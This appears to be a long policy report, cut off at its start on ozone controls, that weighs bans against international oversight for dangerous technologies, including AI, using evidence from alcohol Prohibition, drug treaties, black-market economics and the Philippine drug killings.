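# Banning dangerous technologies or overseeing them internationally: the evidence from black markets and from harm done by states

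## What the dispute is about: bans, oversight and two objections to control

Governments have long tried to control substances and technologies they regard as dangerous, from alcohol and opium to poison gas and the atomic bomb. One way is a prohibition, or ban, which is a rule that forbids making, holding or using something, whether or not anyone checks that people obey. Another is international oversight, in which states agree on rules and a body that answers to more than one state checks that they are followed. The best-known such body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons.

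Since about 2000, engineers, lawyers and policy scholars have argued over whether bans or international oversight, if either, would suit technologies that might one day do more harm than nuclear weapons: engineered germs, machines that build things atom by atom, and artificial intelligence (AI). Critics of bans object that forbidden work continues in secret, where it is more dangerous, and that a state strong enough to stop it everywhere would itself be a catastrophic danger. Both objections are at least partly factual claims, and the past century provides a good deal of evidence on them.

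### Joy's proposal and the replies

The argument took its present shape in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy called for relinquishment, meaning giving up a dangerous line of research altogether. His central argument was that the new technologies are too powerful for anyone to develop shields against them in time, so humanity must hold back the most dangerous ones "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in James Hughes, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, 2007).

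Joy had in mind genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, by which he meant molecular manufacturing, or building objects atom by atom, which was then wholly hypothetical. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a germ or a self-copying machine makes more of itself, so one release can do harm far beyond the scale of the first act, as Joy told Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. The older weapons had also been easier to control. Joy (2000) observed in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* that they often took large plants or rare expertise, while the new technologies would probably be small, portable and within reach of small groups.

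Many of his critics shared the fear and drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If small groups can do the work with ordinary tools, they argued, no ban will find them. The law professor Glenn Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, listed four problems that he thought no prohibition of nanotechnology could overcome:

- **Definition.** A ban on finished molecular assemblers would leave legal a mass of research that converts easily into assemblers, and would push only the last stage underground. A ban wide enough to catch that research would also catch chip-making and much of biotechnology.
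- **Concealment.** Nuclear weapons need large plants and chemical weapons need unusual ingredients. Nanotechnology researchers use computers and special microscopes, which are cheap and which laboratories often build for themselves.
- **Bureaucracy.** Officials would have to approve in advance any research near the forbidden line, which slows legal work and does little to stop the illegal kind.
- **Perfection.** A ban that stops 99.999% of the research but misses a few projects of rogue states would, Reynolds wrote, probably do as much harm as no ban, because those states would hold a monopoly and everyone else would lack countermeasures.

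In *Molecular Manufacturing*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2006) reduced the case against a ban to two premises: attempts to block the research will fail, and they will mainly delay the responsible groups who would have built defences. Joy told Walker that defence has to be perfect too, since it must stop every engineered virus, known and unknown, which he called impossible. His reply mirrors Reynolds's point about perfection, and each side holds the other to a standard that its own remedy cannot meet either. Joy later moved some way towards his critics. In late 2003, as Freitas quotes him, he wanted "to give the good guys a head start".

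Freitas offers weak evidence that bans drive research underground, in an example reprinted from an earlier column by Reynolds. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and German missiles fell on London in the Second World War. Some seventy years separate the two events, and the British law did not apply in Germany, so the example is at most evidence against a ban in one country alone. Reynolds makes a more serious claim in the same column, that researchers would carry on "often under covert government sponsorship, regardless of international agreement". A covert state programme is forbidden work that a government carries out in secret, often after signing the ban. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a real and large example. It grew after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons, as Reynolds and Kopel (2000) pointed out to Joy in *Wait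 a Nano-Second…* within months of his essay.

Phoenix and Treder (2003), of the advocacy group the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, worried more about customers than about governments in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*. Nearly everyone would want a tabletop factory that could make almost any product cheaply. If people were denied one, the unmet demand would "virtually guarantee an uncontrollable black market", meaning trade in goods or services that the law forbids or restricts. They added that a second, independent development project would be both easier and more dangerous than the first. They proposed distributing the factories widely with controls built in. Each factory would need permission from a central computer before making anything, would make only designs with the right cryptographic signature, and would permanently disable itself if someone cut the connection.

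The black-market argument depends on demand, so it applies most to goods that millions of ordinary buyers want, such as whisky, and least to pure weapons such as nerve gas, which hardly anyone wants for private use. Phoenix and Treder also pass quickly over a drawback of their remedy, which is that whoever ran the central computer would decide what everyone on earth could manufacture.

Hughes took a third position. He accepted the danger as Joy described it, but rejected bans because governments "cannot and will not" adopt them. The technologies are dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses, and states will not give up the peaceful ones. A total ban on handling smallpox or anthrax would also stop work on vaccines and detectors, and leave people helpless against natural epidemics. Hughes instead proposed a worldwide system of regulation, with agencies that carry out surveillance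 and verification (checking whether parties to an agreement comply) inside countries, and penalties that range from economic sanctions to military force. For example, he adopted the Harvard biologist George Church's idea that makers of machines that assemble DNA to order would fit them with electronic locators, program them not to assemble the DNA of dangerous germs, sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority.

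Hughes acknowledged that inspections would be difficult. The United States and Russia never agreed to inspections "anytime, anywhere" of their nuclear sites, and companies guard their laboratories as closely as armies do. Small laboratories are hard to find, and he thought the idea of a facility was irrelevant to AI research. But developers now train the most capable AI models in very large data centres full of specialised chips, which is why proposals for AI treaties start with the chips.

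Doubts about banning technology long predate Joy. In the magazine article *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that the earth had become too small for the forces that industry and weapons were releasing. He dismissed prohibition as a "pseudosolution". Useful and harmful techniques, he wrote, lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Military secrecy manages it for perhaps five years, which may be enough for secrecy, but a ban has to last. Because the forbidden techniques would have military value, every state would gain by breaking the ban while others kept it, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority able to do that would have to be so far-reaching and perfect that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems.

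Von Neumann expected people to ignore the "counsel of restraint" unless the feared disasters had already happened. States have since outlawed germ weapons and poison gas without any world authority of the kind he described, so he seems to have been too pessimistic about treaties. But he was writing about stopping the invention and development of a technology, and both treaties leave the underlying science legal.

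### Two questions inside one

Bans and oversight can be combined, and hardly any of these critics opposes every ban. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, warned that giving up whole fields would push them underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. In the same essay he endorsed "fine-grained" relinquishment, for instance of machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Freitas wanted a legal ban on such machines, backed by international sanctions. Reynolds preferred modest regulation on the model of early genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on a moratorium for certain experiments in 1974 and replaced it with safety guidelines after a conference in 1975. He allowed that a moratorium on some particular part of nanotechnology might make sense one day. Oversight also requires prohibition, because inspectors need a rule to inspect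 against. The IAEA's inspectors, for example, spend their time checking that states are not doing something forbidden.

Freitas's survey of existing law covers a range of explosives. Anyone may buy a highway flare, most American states restrict small explosives to licensed professionals, and plastic explosives are reserved for the military. Only a handful of nations may possess nuclear explosives, under treaties with an international inspection agency. From flares to nuclear explosives, how much the law forbids and who checks compliance change together. But they can also vary separately, since a sweeping ban can have no inspectors and a narrow one can have an international corps of them. Phoenix and Treder similarly criticized debates that run along one line from total relinquishment to total freedom, but they proposed two different dimensions, control of the factories and control of the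 products.

On the axes of scope and checking, the controls that later sections examine fall roughly as follows.

| How much the rule forbids | No inspectors | Each state's own police or officials | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all making and selling | – | Alcohol in the United States, 1920–1933 | Ozone-destroying chemicals; a halt to the most capable AI (proposed) |
| All but approved uses or buyers | – | Drugs; American exports of AI chips | AI development under joint oversight (proposed) |
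| Weapons, or only the most dangerous acts | Biological weapons | – | Chemical weapons; nuclear weapons; worldwide surveillance (proposed) |

The table's categories are coarse. The main nuclear treaty, for example, lets five states keep their bombs, and the ozone treaty relies more on government reports than on factory visits. The most useful comparison is between the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which are similar in scope but differ greatly in how compliance is checked. A difference in how well they have worked is therefore some evidence about inspection, though the weapons also differ. The table leaves out mass killing by governments because it is not a technology under control. It bears instead on the case against control, as evidence of what states have done with great power over their own people.

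### The two objections as arguments

Written out with its steps, the objection that bans backfire runs like this:

1. A ban on a dangerous technology stops some of the work and not all of it.
2. The rest moves out of sight, into black markets and covert state programmes, or by displacement, which is the move of a restricted activity to another place, product or supplier.
3. Hidden work is more dangerous, project for project, than open work, because nobody supervises it and the people who do it are less scrupulous.
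4. The ban also holds back law-abiding people who would have built defences.
5. The danger added in steps 3 and 4 is greater than the danger removed in step 1.
6. Therefore the ban leaves the world in more danger than before.

Almost everyone grants the first premise. The second and third are plausible and can be checked case by case. Whether the fourth holds depends on how lawmakers draft the ban, since they can exempt defensive research. The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise, which is a claim about quantities. Reynolds, Freitas and Kurzweil all assert some version of it, but none of them quantifies how much more dangerous the hidden work would be.

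The second objection is about the enforcer:

1. Where small groups can pursue a technology with ordinary tools, a ban works only if some authority watches nearly everyone, everywhere.
2. An authority that can watch and punish on that scale has power that nobody outside it can check.
3. Governments with unchecked power have killed their own people in very large numbers. The political scientist R. J. Rummel's term is democide: the killing of unarmed people by governments, not counting deaths in battle.
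4. A worldwide authority of this kind could therefore do harm on the scale of the disaster it was meant to prevent.
5. Therefore enforcing the ban exchanges one catastrophic risk for another.

Versions of this objection appeared early. In an online post on how to regulate nanotechnology, Phoenix wrote that total control would probably require either forcibly destroying the world's technological base or "pervasive and invasive surveillance" of all human activity, with everyone living under an absolute dictatorship. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy from the Extropy Institute, a think tank that favours using technology to enhance human beings, also argued that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and fail anyway. Reynolds saw a milder form of the danger in leaving nanotechnology to the armed forces, since officials with a secret cure for ageing could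 give it to their political supporters.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which is a claim about how visible a technology is. The premise seems right for something a few people could do in a rented room. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "vulnerable world" hypothesis concerns inventions of this sort, accepts it and considers worldwide surveillance necessary for survival. But inspectors can oversee a technology that needs a uranium enrichment plant without monitoring private homes, because they only have to visit a few hundred plants and mostly watch governments and large firms. Hughes made a related reply, arguing that the worst threats come from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed countries, and that free societies are easier to inspect because unions and citizens' groups can raise the alarm. If he is right, some kinds of oversight need more openness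 rather than more state power over citizens.

The first objection applies if enforcement is too weak to reach hidden work, and the second applies if it is strong enough to reach everything. Together they form a dilemma, which fails if control can be strict enough to cut the danger substantially but limited enough not to create a tyranny. Phoenix ended the post by asking for such a middle path. Whether one exists probably varies by technology.

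### How leaky a ban can be

The two calculations below make the fifth premise of the backfire argument precise. They are this report's own illustrations, not estimates for any real technology.

Suppose there are *N* projects, each with expected harm *h*, so that the total is *Nh*. A ban removes a share *e* of them and makes each of the others *k* times as dangerous. The factor *k* covers everything that gets worse: careless work in hiding, nastier people, missing defences. The new total is (1 − *e*)*N* × *kh*, and dividing by the old total gives the break-even condition. The ban backfires only when

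(1 − *e*)*k* > 1.

If the ban removes 70% of the activity, each remaining project must become more than 3.3 times as dangerous before the world is worse off. The threshold is 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90%, and 100,000 times for the ban in Reynolds's example, which stops 99.999%. Projects that have moved abroad do not count towards *e*, so a ban that displaces many projects can look far more effective than it is.

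Reynolds would presumably object that harms do not add up like this when a single success is enough for disaster. If a hundred independent actors each have a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With only ten actors, it falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10%. Even a ban that misses one actor in ten therefore removes most of the risk. To bring the risk back up to 63%, each of the ten would need a chance of about 9.6%, nearly the same tenfold increase that the simpler formula gives.

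Reynolds is still right in two situations. The first is when each remaining actor is likely to succeed. If each has a 50% chance, ten of them bring disaster with a probability of 99.9%, so removing the other ninety achieves almost nothing. A single capable state that is determined to cheat has much the same effect. The second is when the risk recurs every year. If the 1% is a yearly chance, ten actors reach in ten years the 63% that a hundred would reach in one. The ban then delays the disaster, and its value depends on what people do with the extra time, which is von Neumann's point about bans having to last.

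The number of actors is also a weaker guide to the risk when they copy from one another or buy from the same smuggler, because their successes and failures are then not independent.

### Five questions for every case

Real cases seldom provide a clear figure for *e* and almost never provide one for *k*, but they do provide partial answers to five questions. The following sections use these questions to examine each case.

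1. **What was forbidden?** This means the exact act, the exceptions and the quantities. For AI the unit is often the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.
2. **Who checked?** The answer may be nobody, the state's own police, or inspectors from outside. It matters too whether they could discover cheating within the breakout time, the time a party would need to reach the forbidden capability once it starts to cheat.
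3. **How much went on in secret?** This is the nearest thing to a measurement of 1 − *e*. It is always an estimate, because successful cheats leave few records.
4. **Who cheated?** Smugglers and private firms call for different remedies than a government that has signed the treaty and runs the forbidden laboratory itself.
5. **What harm did the control do?** The count includes people whom the enforcers killed or imprisoned, poisonings from illegal goods, useful work that stopped, and wars that governments justified as enforcement.

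## Alcohol and drugs: how large the illegal market grows under a ban

Most people who say that bans drive an activity underground have alcohol prohibition in the United States in mind. From January 1920 to December 1933, the Constitution outlawed making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting "intoxicating liquors", which Congress defined as almost any drink above 0.5% alcohol. Drinking stayed legal, as did communion wine, whisky on a doctor's prescription and alcohol for industry, but some of the alcohol allowed under each of these exceptions was diverted to the illegal market. The federal government began enforcing the ban with roughly 1,500 agents for the whole country and left much of the work to state police, some of whom had little interest in doing it.

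### How much Americans went on drinking

Bootleggers didn't report their sales, so economists have to infer consumption from the harm it caused. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used records of deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths that doctors attributed to alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. Official consumption figures exist for the years before and after the ban, so economists can estimate how much each of these measures changes when drinking changes, and then use the records from the 1920s to estimate consumption in that decade.

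They found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose within several years to between 60 and 70%. By the break-even condition, the remaining drinking would have had to become 3.3 times as harmful to cancel the early gain, but only about 1.4 to 1.7 times to cancel the later one.

All four records have faults. Arrests depend on how strictly the police enforce the law. Poisonous liquor can raise the count of alcoholism deaths even if people drink less. Cirrhosis deaths are probably the best measure, but they fall quickly when drinkers stop, because the liver partly recovers, and rise slowly, because new heavy drinking takes years or decades to kill. They may therefore understate how far drinking rose again. State bans and wartime restrictions had also begun to cut drinking before 1920, so the federal ban did not cause that part of the fall.

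Miron and Zwiebel estimate that Americans drank about as much just after repeal as in the ban's last years, and took roughly another decade to return to the level before the ban. This is the most awkward finding for defenders of the ban, because it may mean that the law was stopping very little drinking by 1933. But the Depression and a decade of changed habits may instead have kept consumption down after repeal. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, suggested that the ban might have had little effect because it may never have raised prices much, since bootleggers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply.

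### Murders and poisoned liquor

The recorded homicide rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 people in 1920 to nearly 10 in 1933, and fell after repeal. One obvious explanation is that people in an illegal trade cannot take disputes to court. But the rate had been rising before the ban, and the national figures covered only states that registered deaths to a federal standard. Several violent Southern and Western states joined the count during the 1920s, which by itself raised the average. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, a survey of bans well beyond drugs, thinks that Prohibition "may not even have increased violence overall". Gangsters certainly killed one another over liquor, but it is still unsettled how much that added to the national total.

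The government also did harm directly. Since 1906 it had required manufacturers to make untaxed industrial alcohol undrinkable, often by adding methanol, which blinds and kills. Bootleggers stole the alcohol and hired chemists to clean it. In the mid-1920s officials responded by ordering more poisonous formulas, knowing that people would drink some of the alcohol.

The usual death toll of at least 10,000 is poorly supported. It comes from a 2010 magazine article by the science writer Deborah Blum, who credited it to "some estimates". In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) note that a large literature stresses deaths from adulterated alcohol but never precisely quantifies them. Their own evidence is indirect. Cities repealed at different times, and the death rate from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6% where repeal came.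 That category includes accidental poisoning, so bad liquor probably killed a good many people, but the figure cannot separate deaths caused by the government's methanol from those caused by contaminated moonshine.

*Legalise It*, a column by the same economists reposted on Naked Capitalism, attributes 4,493 extra infant deaths a year to repeal, and gives some evidence that problem drinkers drank more during pregnancy. Infant deaths rose by similar amounts in counties that allowed sales and in neighbouring counties that did not, apparently because people drove across the county line to buy alcohol. The doubtful figure of 10,000 poisonings during the ban averages a little over 700 a year over its fourteen years. Even if the true number was several times higher, the infant deaths attributed to repeal are enough to make it uncertain whether the ban raised or lowered mortality overall.

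### A nearly worldwide ban on drugs

The American ban on alcohol was a national law, while drug control rests on three treaties that nearly every state has joined. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers opium, heroin, cocaine and cannabis. A 1971 convention added synthetic substances such as amphetamines and LSD, and a 1988 convention required states to make trafficking a crime and to control the chemicals used to make drugs. The treaties allow medical and scientific use.

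The International Narcotics Control Board, a body of thirteen experts in Vienna, monitors the lawful trade in controlled drugs. Each government tells the Board how much morphine and other controlled medicine it will need, and reports what it makes, imports and exports. The Board compares the figures and asks for explanations when they do not match. It can also recommend that other states stop trading controlled medicines with a state that breaks the rules. It has no inspectors to search for secret laboratories. Each state's police are responsible for catching traffickers, whose trade does not appear in the figures that governments report.

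The illegal drug market is very large. It had 331 million users in 2024, according to the newest World Drug Report from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), as reported in UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Of these, 256 million used cannabis, 63 million opioids, 32 million amphetamines and 25 million cocaine, and some people used more than one. The International Drug Policy Consortium, a network that campaigns for reform, argues in *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) that the report shows a market as "resilient, adaptable and profitable as ever". The number of users has risen by 34% in a decade, partly because of population growth and better counting, as UNODC's research chief, Chloé Carpentier, acknowledged at a launch event (United Nations, 2026). The share of people aged 15 to 64 who use drugs rose less,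 from 5.2% to 6.2%.

The campaigners' best evidence is cocaine. Output reached about 4,100 tons in 2024, four times the level of a decade earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (2026). Opium production, by contrast, has fallen. UNODC's *List of findings* puts world production at 2,100 tons in 2025, more than 70% below 2022, because the Taliban banned the crop in Afghanistan and enforced the ban. Stefan Anderson's *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated* (2026) reports that Afghan output fell from 6,200 tons to an estimated 296, and that the price of heroin in twelve major markets doubled to nearly $500 per pure gram.

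Increased production in other countries replaced little of the lost Afghan opium. Myanmar's harvest grew from 420 tons in 2021 to just over 1,000 in 2025, an increase equal to about a tenth of what Afghanistan stopped producing. UNODC attributes that growth to Myanmar's civil war, not to the Afghan shortage. A ban on production can therefore work, at least when the crop grows in open fields and few farmers dare to defy the government. Whether it reduces harm depends on what heroin users take instead.

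### What illicit trade is worth

The usually quoted UN figure for the drug market's retail value, about $320 billion a year, comes from an estimate for 2003. Estimates for all illicit trade vary even more. In 2011 UNODC put the proceeds of transnational organised crime at about $870 billion a year. In 2017 Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, estimated the total for eleven kinds of crime at $1.6 trillion to $2.2 trillion.

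Analysts estimate the value of a drug market from supply, by subtracting seizures from production and multiplying by a price, or from demand, by multiplying the number of users by what each is thought to spend. For counterfeits, they scale up from what customs officers happen to catch. Every step involves guesswork, and the choice of price alone can affect the total more than all the other guesses. At $2,000 a kilogram, a round figure for the price near the laboratory, the 4,100 tons of cocaine produced in 2024 would be worth about $8 billion. At a street price of $100 per pure gram, the same cocaine would be worth $410 billion if police seized none of it.

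Much of the remaining spread comes from differences in what the estimates count. A total that includes counterfeit goods and smuggled cigarettes will be much larger than one limited to drugs, guns and people. Counterfeit goods, at roughly $1 trillion, make up about half of Global Financial Integrity's total. Caulkins cites an OECD estimate of up to $509 billion for counterfeit and pirated goods in 2016, but advises taking such estimates with "more than a few grains of salt". He puts illegal fishing at $15 billion to $36 billion.

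A total of this kind doesn't measure how much of an activity a ban has prevented. Measuring that for cocaine would require knowing how much people would buy if shops sold it, which nobody knows.

### Why enforcement raises prices, and often revenue

The economists Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out what happens when police press harder on sellers. Their model begins with what it costs to deliver one gram. Let *c* be the cost in a legal market, *A* the extra spending on hiding, and *F* the punishment per gram if the police catch the smuggler, expressed in money. Let *p* be the chance of being caught. A caught smuggler also loses the goods, so the grams that arrive have to pay for the grams that do not. With θ = *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of capture, the competitive price is

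*P* = (*c* + *A*)(1 + θ) + θ*F*.

Take invented numbers: *c* is $10, *A* is $20, *F* is $50 and the chance of capture is one in five, so θ is 0.25. The price is then 30 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 50, or $50, five times the legal cost. Now the police raise the chance of capture to one in three, which makes θ 0.5. If smugglers go on hiding as before, the price becomes 30 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 50, or $70. (In the full model they adjust their spending on hiding to keep costs down, so the price would rise slightly less.)

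The effect on sales depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. Becker and colleagues interpret the evidence as suggesting an elasticity of about −0.5 for drugs. Economists call such demand inelastic because purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. The results below assume that buyers bought 1,000 grams at the old price.

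| | Price per gram | Grams sold | Sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | $50 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| After, elasticity −0.5 | $70 | 845 | about $59,200 |
| After, elasticity −1.5 | $70 | 604 | about $42,300 |

When demand is inelastic, the crackdown cuts use of the drug by 15% but raises the trade's revenue by 18%. For small changes, revenue rises by (1 + ε) times the percentage rise in costs, where ε is the elasticity of demand, so revenue goes up whenever ε is between 0 and −1. In a competitive market the extra revenue covers boats, bribes, lost cargo and compensation for the risk of prison, so it need not make the average smuggler rich. But smugglers who escape capture make more than before, and society uses more resources to supply less of the drug.

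Becker and colleagues conclude from this that when demand is inelastic, enforcement is a mistake even if it costs nothing, unless the marginal gram has negative value to society, counting the pleasure of the person who takes it. At an elasticity of −0.5, their formula requires the gram's net harm to exceed its price. They would rather legalise drugs and tax them. A tax can raise the price just as far, perhaps further, and the extra money goes to the treasury instead of into evasion. They allow for some sellers going underground to avoid the tax.

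Miron, a supporter of full legalisation, argues in *Libertarian Land* (2026) that dropping penalties only for possession makes the illegal market grow, because drugs become more attractive to buy while criminals still supply them. He accepts a new finding that such reforms in Oregon and Washington raised overdoses. Caulkins thinks Oregon's rise is perhaps more likely to be due to fentanyl, which happened to arrive at the same time.

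Cocaine has become cheaper in Europe despite greater enforcement, the opposite of what the price model predicts. Street prices fell by 18% between 2014 and 2024 while purity rose by 44%, according to figures from the EU's drugs agency that Miron quotes from the *Financial Times*. Per pure gram, that is a drop of about 43%. Police have stepped up interceptions at the big North Sea ports, and traffickers have moved to smaller ports and to drop-offs at sea. Europol's acting chief calls this displacement a "waterbed effect". The ban still makes cocaine far more expensive than a legal crop product would be, but additional enforcement seems to have added very little to that effect.

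### Whether bans make drugs stronger

In the 1980s the American activist Richard Cowan proposed an "Iron Law of Prohibition", which holds that tougher enforcement leads to stronger drugs. If smugglers run the same risk whatever is in the suitcase, they will fill it with the drug that packs in the most doses. American bootleggers, for example, preferred whisky to beer. If the claim holds generally, bans make each remaining sale more dangerous, and critics of technology bans fear the same effect.

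Fentanyl is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin, costs less to make and needs no poppy field. Overdose deaths in the United States peaked at about 110,000 in 2023. Nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl, have turned up in 37 countries since 2019. Stefan Anderson reports that British authorities linked them to about 750 deaths between June 2023 and August 2025.

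Caulkins, however, lists facts that don't fit such a law. Seized American marijuana never averaged above 5% THC, its main active ingredient, before 2000. Legal shops now routinely sell flower above 20%, and extracts of 60 or even 90%. Heroin traffickers dilute their product well before it reaches the customer's country. Much fentanyl crosses the American border in fake pills that contain about 2 milligrams of the drug in a tablet weighing 100 milligrams or more, though smugglers trying to save space would carry it in a purer form.

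The opioid crisis also fits the theory badly. It began with a legal painkiller, OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma marketed aggressively and doctors overprescribed. Heroin had been illegal in the United States for about ninety years before fentanyl began to replace it on a large scale, so the ban alone cannot explain the timing. Cheap chemical supplies and online trade probably explain more of it.

Part of the argument still holds. Dealers mixed fentanyl into the heroin supply although users had not asked for it, and many buyers did not know at first. A licensed seller would have had to label the dose. The spread of new substances is even more clearly linked to the law, because chemists alter molecules so that they no longer match the banned list. Governments have placed 92 such substances under international control since 2014, and 118 previously unknown ones appeared in 2024. Carpentier points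 out that their total harm has so far been limited, since none has become as popular as the drug it imitates.

The ban rewarded sellers for using potent opioids, though it did not create them, and left buyers with no way of knowing what was in the packet. Afghanistan's opium ban, the most successful drug ban in decades, may soon provide a better test. UNODC expects stocks of Afghan opium to run out around the end of 2026 and a major shortage to follow in 2027. If heroin users in Europe then move to nitazenes in large numbers, the ban will have made the market deadlier. The number of new synthetic opioids reported in Europe rose by more than 80% in 2024, but that is only an early sign. The danger can also change while the law stays the same. In the United States, opioid deaths involving fentanyl fell by more than a third in 2024, which UNODC credits to a shrinking supply, treatment and wider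 access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

### What the enforcers did

UNODC (2026) estimates that 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, about two thirds of them for use or possession, and that courts convicted around 2.2 million. Drug control can also make it harder for patients to get painkillers. West and Central Africa had 25 standard daily doses of opioid painkillers per million people, against nearly 18,000 in high-income countries. Much of the gap comes from poverty, weak supply chains, a lack of trained staff and fear of addiction. Strict drug laws are likely to increase that fear.

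The Philippines is the worst recent case of killing in the name of drug control. Rodrigo Duterte became president in June 2016 after promising to kill drug dealers. By the government's count, police killed about 6,250 people in anti-drug operations before the end of May 2022. That count leaves out thousands of shootings by unidentified gunmen. Rights groups and witnesses say some of these gunmen worked with or for the police. Using outside estimates, the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court (ICC) estimated that between 12,000 and 30,000 people were killed from July 2016 to March 2019 alone. The counts differ partly because they define the killings differently, and partly because the police who do the killing also write the reports, which makes undercounting likely.

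The Philippines surrendered Duterte to the court in March 2025. The judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity in April 2026 and later found him fit to stand trial (ICC, *Situation in the Philippines*, 2026). The trial opened on 30 November, and he pleaded not guilty to all charges (AFP, *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026). The charges cover killings when he was mayor of Davao and when he was president. The deputy prosecutor told the court that Duterte had been "clear and unapologetic" about his aim of neutralising alleged criminals, including by murder (Gavilan, *ICC deputy prosecutor*, 2026). In 2025 the prosecution had charged him over at least 76 killings, a tiny share of any of the totals.

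These deaths are evidence of what a state may do under cover of a ban, but weaker evidence that a ban requires such killing. Nearly every country has joined the same three treaties, which do not call for killing suspects, and most governments enforce them without death squads. But the drug war gave Duterte a popular cause and a group of people the public would let him kill, and the international system that supervised the treaties had no power to stop him. The ICC acted years later, under a different treaty.

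Violence of this kind does not reliably reduce supply either. The United States has been attacking boats off South and Central America that it says carry drugs. American drug enforcement analysts found that the strikes had not affected the supply or price of cocaine in the United States, according to a *Washington Post* report that Miron quotes. Traffickers switched to larger boats and stayed closer to the coast.

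### The case for bans, and a way to choose them

Legal drugs kill far more people than illegal ones, which counts against calling drug prohibition a simple failure. Tobacco kills around 8 million people a year and alcohol 2.6 million. UNODC attributes 492,000 deaths in 2023 to illicit drugs, of which 172,500 were direct deaths such as overdoses. Most of the rest came from infections caught from shared needles, mainly hepatitis C.

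Much of the difference comes from the number of users. Roughly 1.2 billion people use tobacco, so it kills six or seven of every thousand users each year, compared with about one and a half for illicit drugs. But most users of illicit drugs take only cannabis. If the deaths fall mainly on the 63 million people who use opioids, as the causes of death suggest, their risk is close to that of smokers. Defenders of the ban can reasonably say that legal companies, with shops and advertising, have spread a deadly habit much further than any cartel has. If every corner shop sold heroin for a few dollars a gram, more than 63 million people would very likely use it.

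Most bans do not create a serious black market. Parts of the United States prohibit horse meat, foie gras, unpasteurised milk and lawn mowers without a safety switch, and none of these bans has made criminal gangs rich. Caulkins points out that people overlook successful bans because little happens afterwards. He also disputes that black markets are inherently violent. Counterfeiting is one of the largest by value but involves relatively little violence.

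The economist Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel Prize for work on market design, says in an interview for Reason's *How Moral Panic Creates Black Markets* that black markets tend to appear where demand persists. He adds that a ban, like a market, needs social support to function. Almost nobody wants a more dangerous lawn mower, and a neighbour who saw one would feel free to report it. In 1925, millions of Americans wanted to drink, and so did many of the neighbours who could have reported them.

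Caulkins proposes that governments carry out an "Illegal Market Impact Assessment" before they impose or lift a ban. It would be modelled on the environmental assessments that precede large building projects, and would estimate whether criminals are likely to supply the banned good and with what consequences. American officials who decide whether to prohibit a new drug now look at its pharmacology, its potential for abuse and current patterns of use, but they have no explicit duty to consider who will sell it once it is illegal.

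He acknowledges several obstacles. An assessment takes time, and sometimes the best moment for a ban is before any market has formed. A rule that required assessments only for large illegal markets would be circular, since nobody knows a market's size until the assessment is done. Congress also rarely binds itself with the procedures it imposes on agencies. He concludes that for now the idea may be more of a vision than a concrete plan. Even so, an assessment would have been useful in 1919, before Prohibition took effect.

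### From drugs to rare and costly technologies

An assessment of a ban on a material such as enriched uranium would look very different from one on cocaine. Hundreds of millions of people use illegal drugs at least once a year, many of them regularly, so when a dealer goes to prison, another takes over the customers. Very few people want fissile material and very few can make it, so supply may fall when police or inspectors close one supplier. Chemists can also get round a drug law by changing a molecule, which is not possible with uranium.

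In arguing against enforcement, Becker and colleagues assume that the product does limited harm and that its buyers value it. But if one more unit of a product could kill a million people, its value to society is far enough below zero to meet their threshold for enforcement, and even wasteful enforcement may be well worth the money.

Demand for weapons can also be inelastic. A government determined to have a weapon will pay almost any price, and it has more money than an addict. A few sales to such a buyer can support a smuggling network and do more damage than thousands of sales to anyone else, so a low volume of illegal trade is less reassuring than it would be for cocaine.

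Goods such as refrigerants and advanced AI chips fall between heroin and uranium on this scale. They have thousands of legitimate buyers, but they are also smuggled. A technology's position on the scale can change. Opium poppies grow in fields that satellites can photograph and the Taliban could clear, whereas a competent chemist can make nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids, in a single room with some unregulated ingredients.

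## Ozone-destroying chemicals: a phase-out whose cheats were detected

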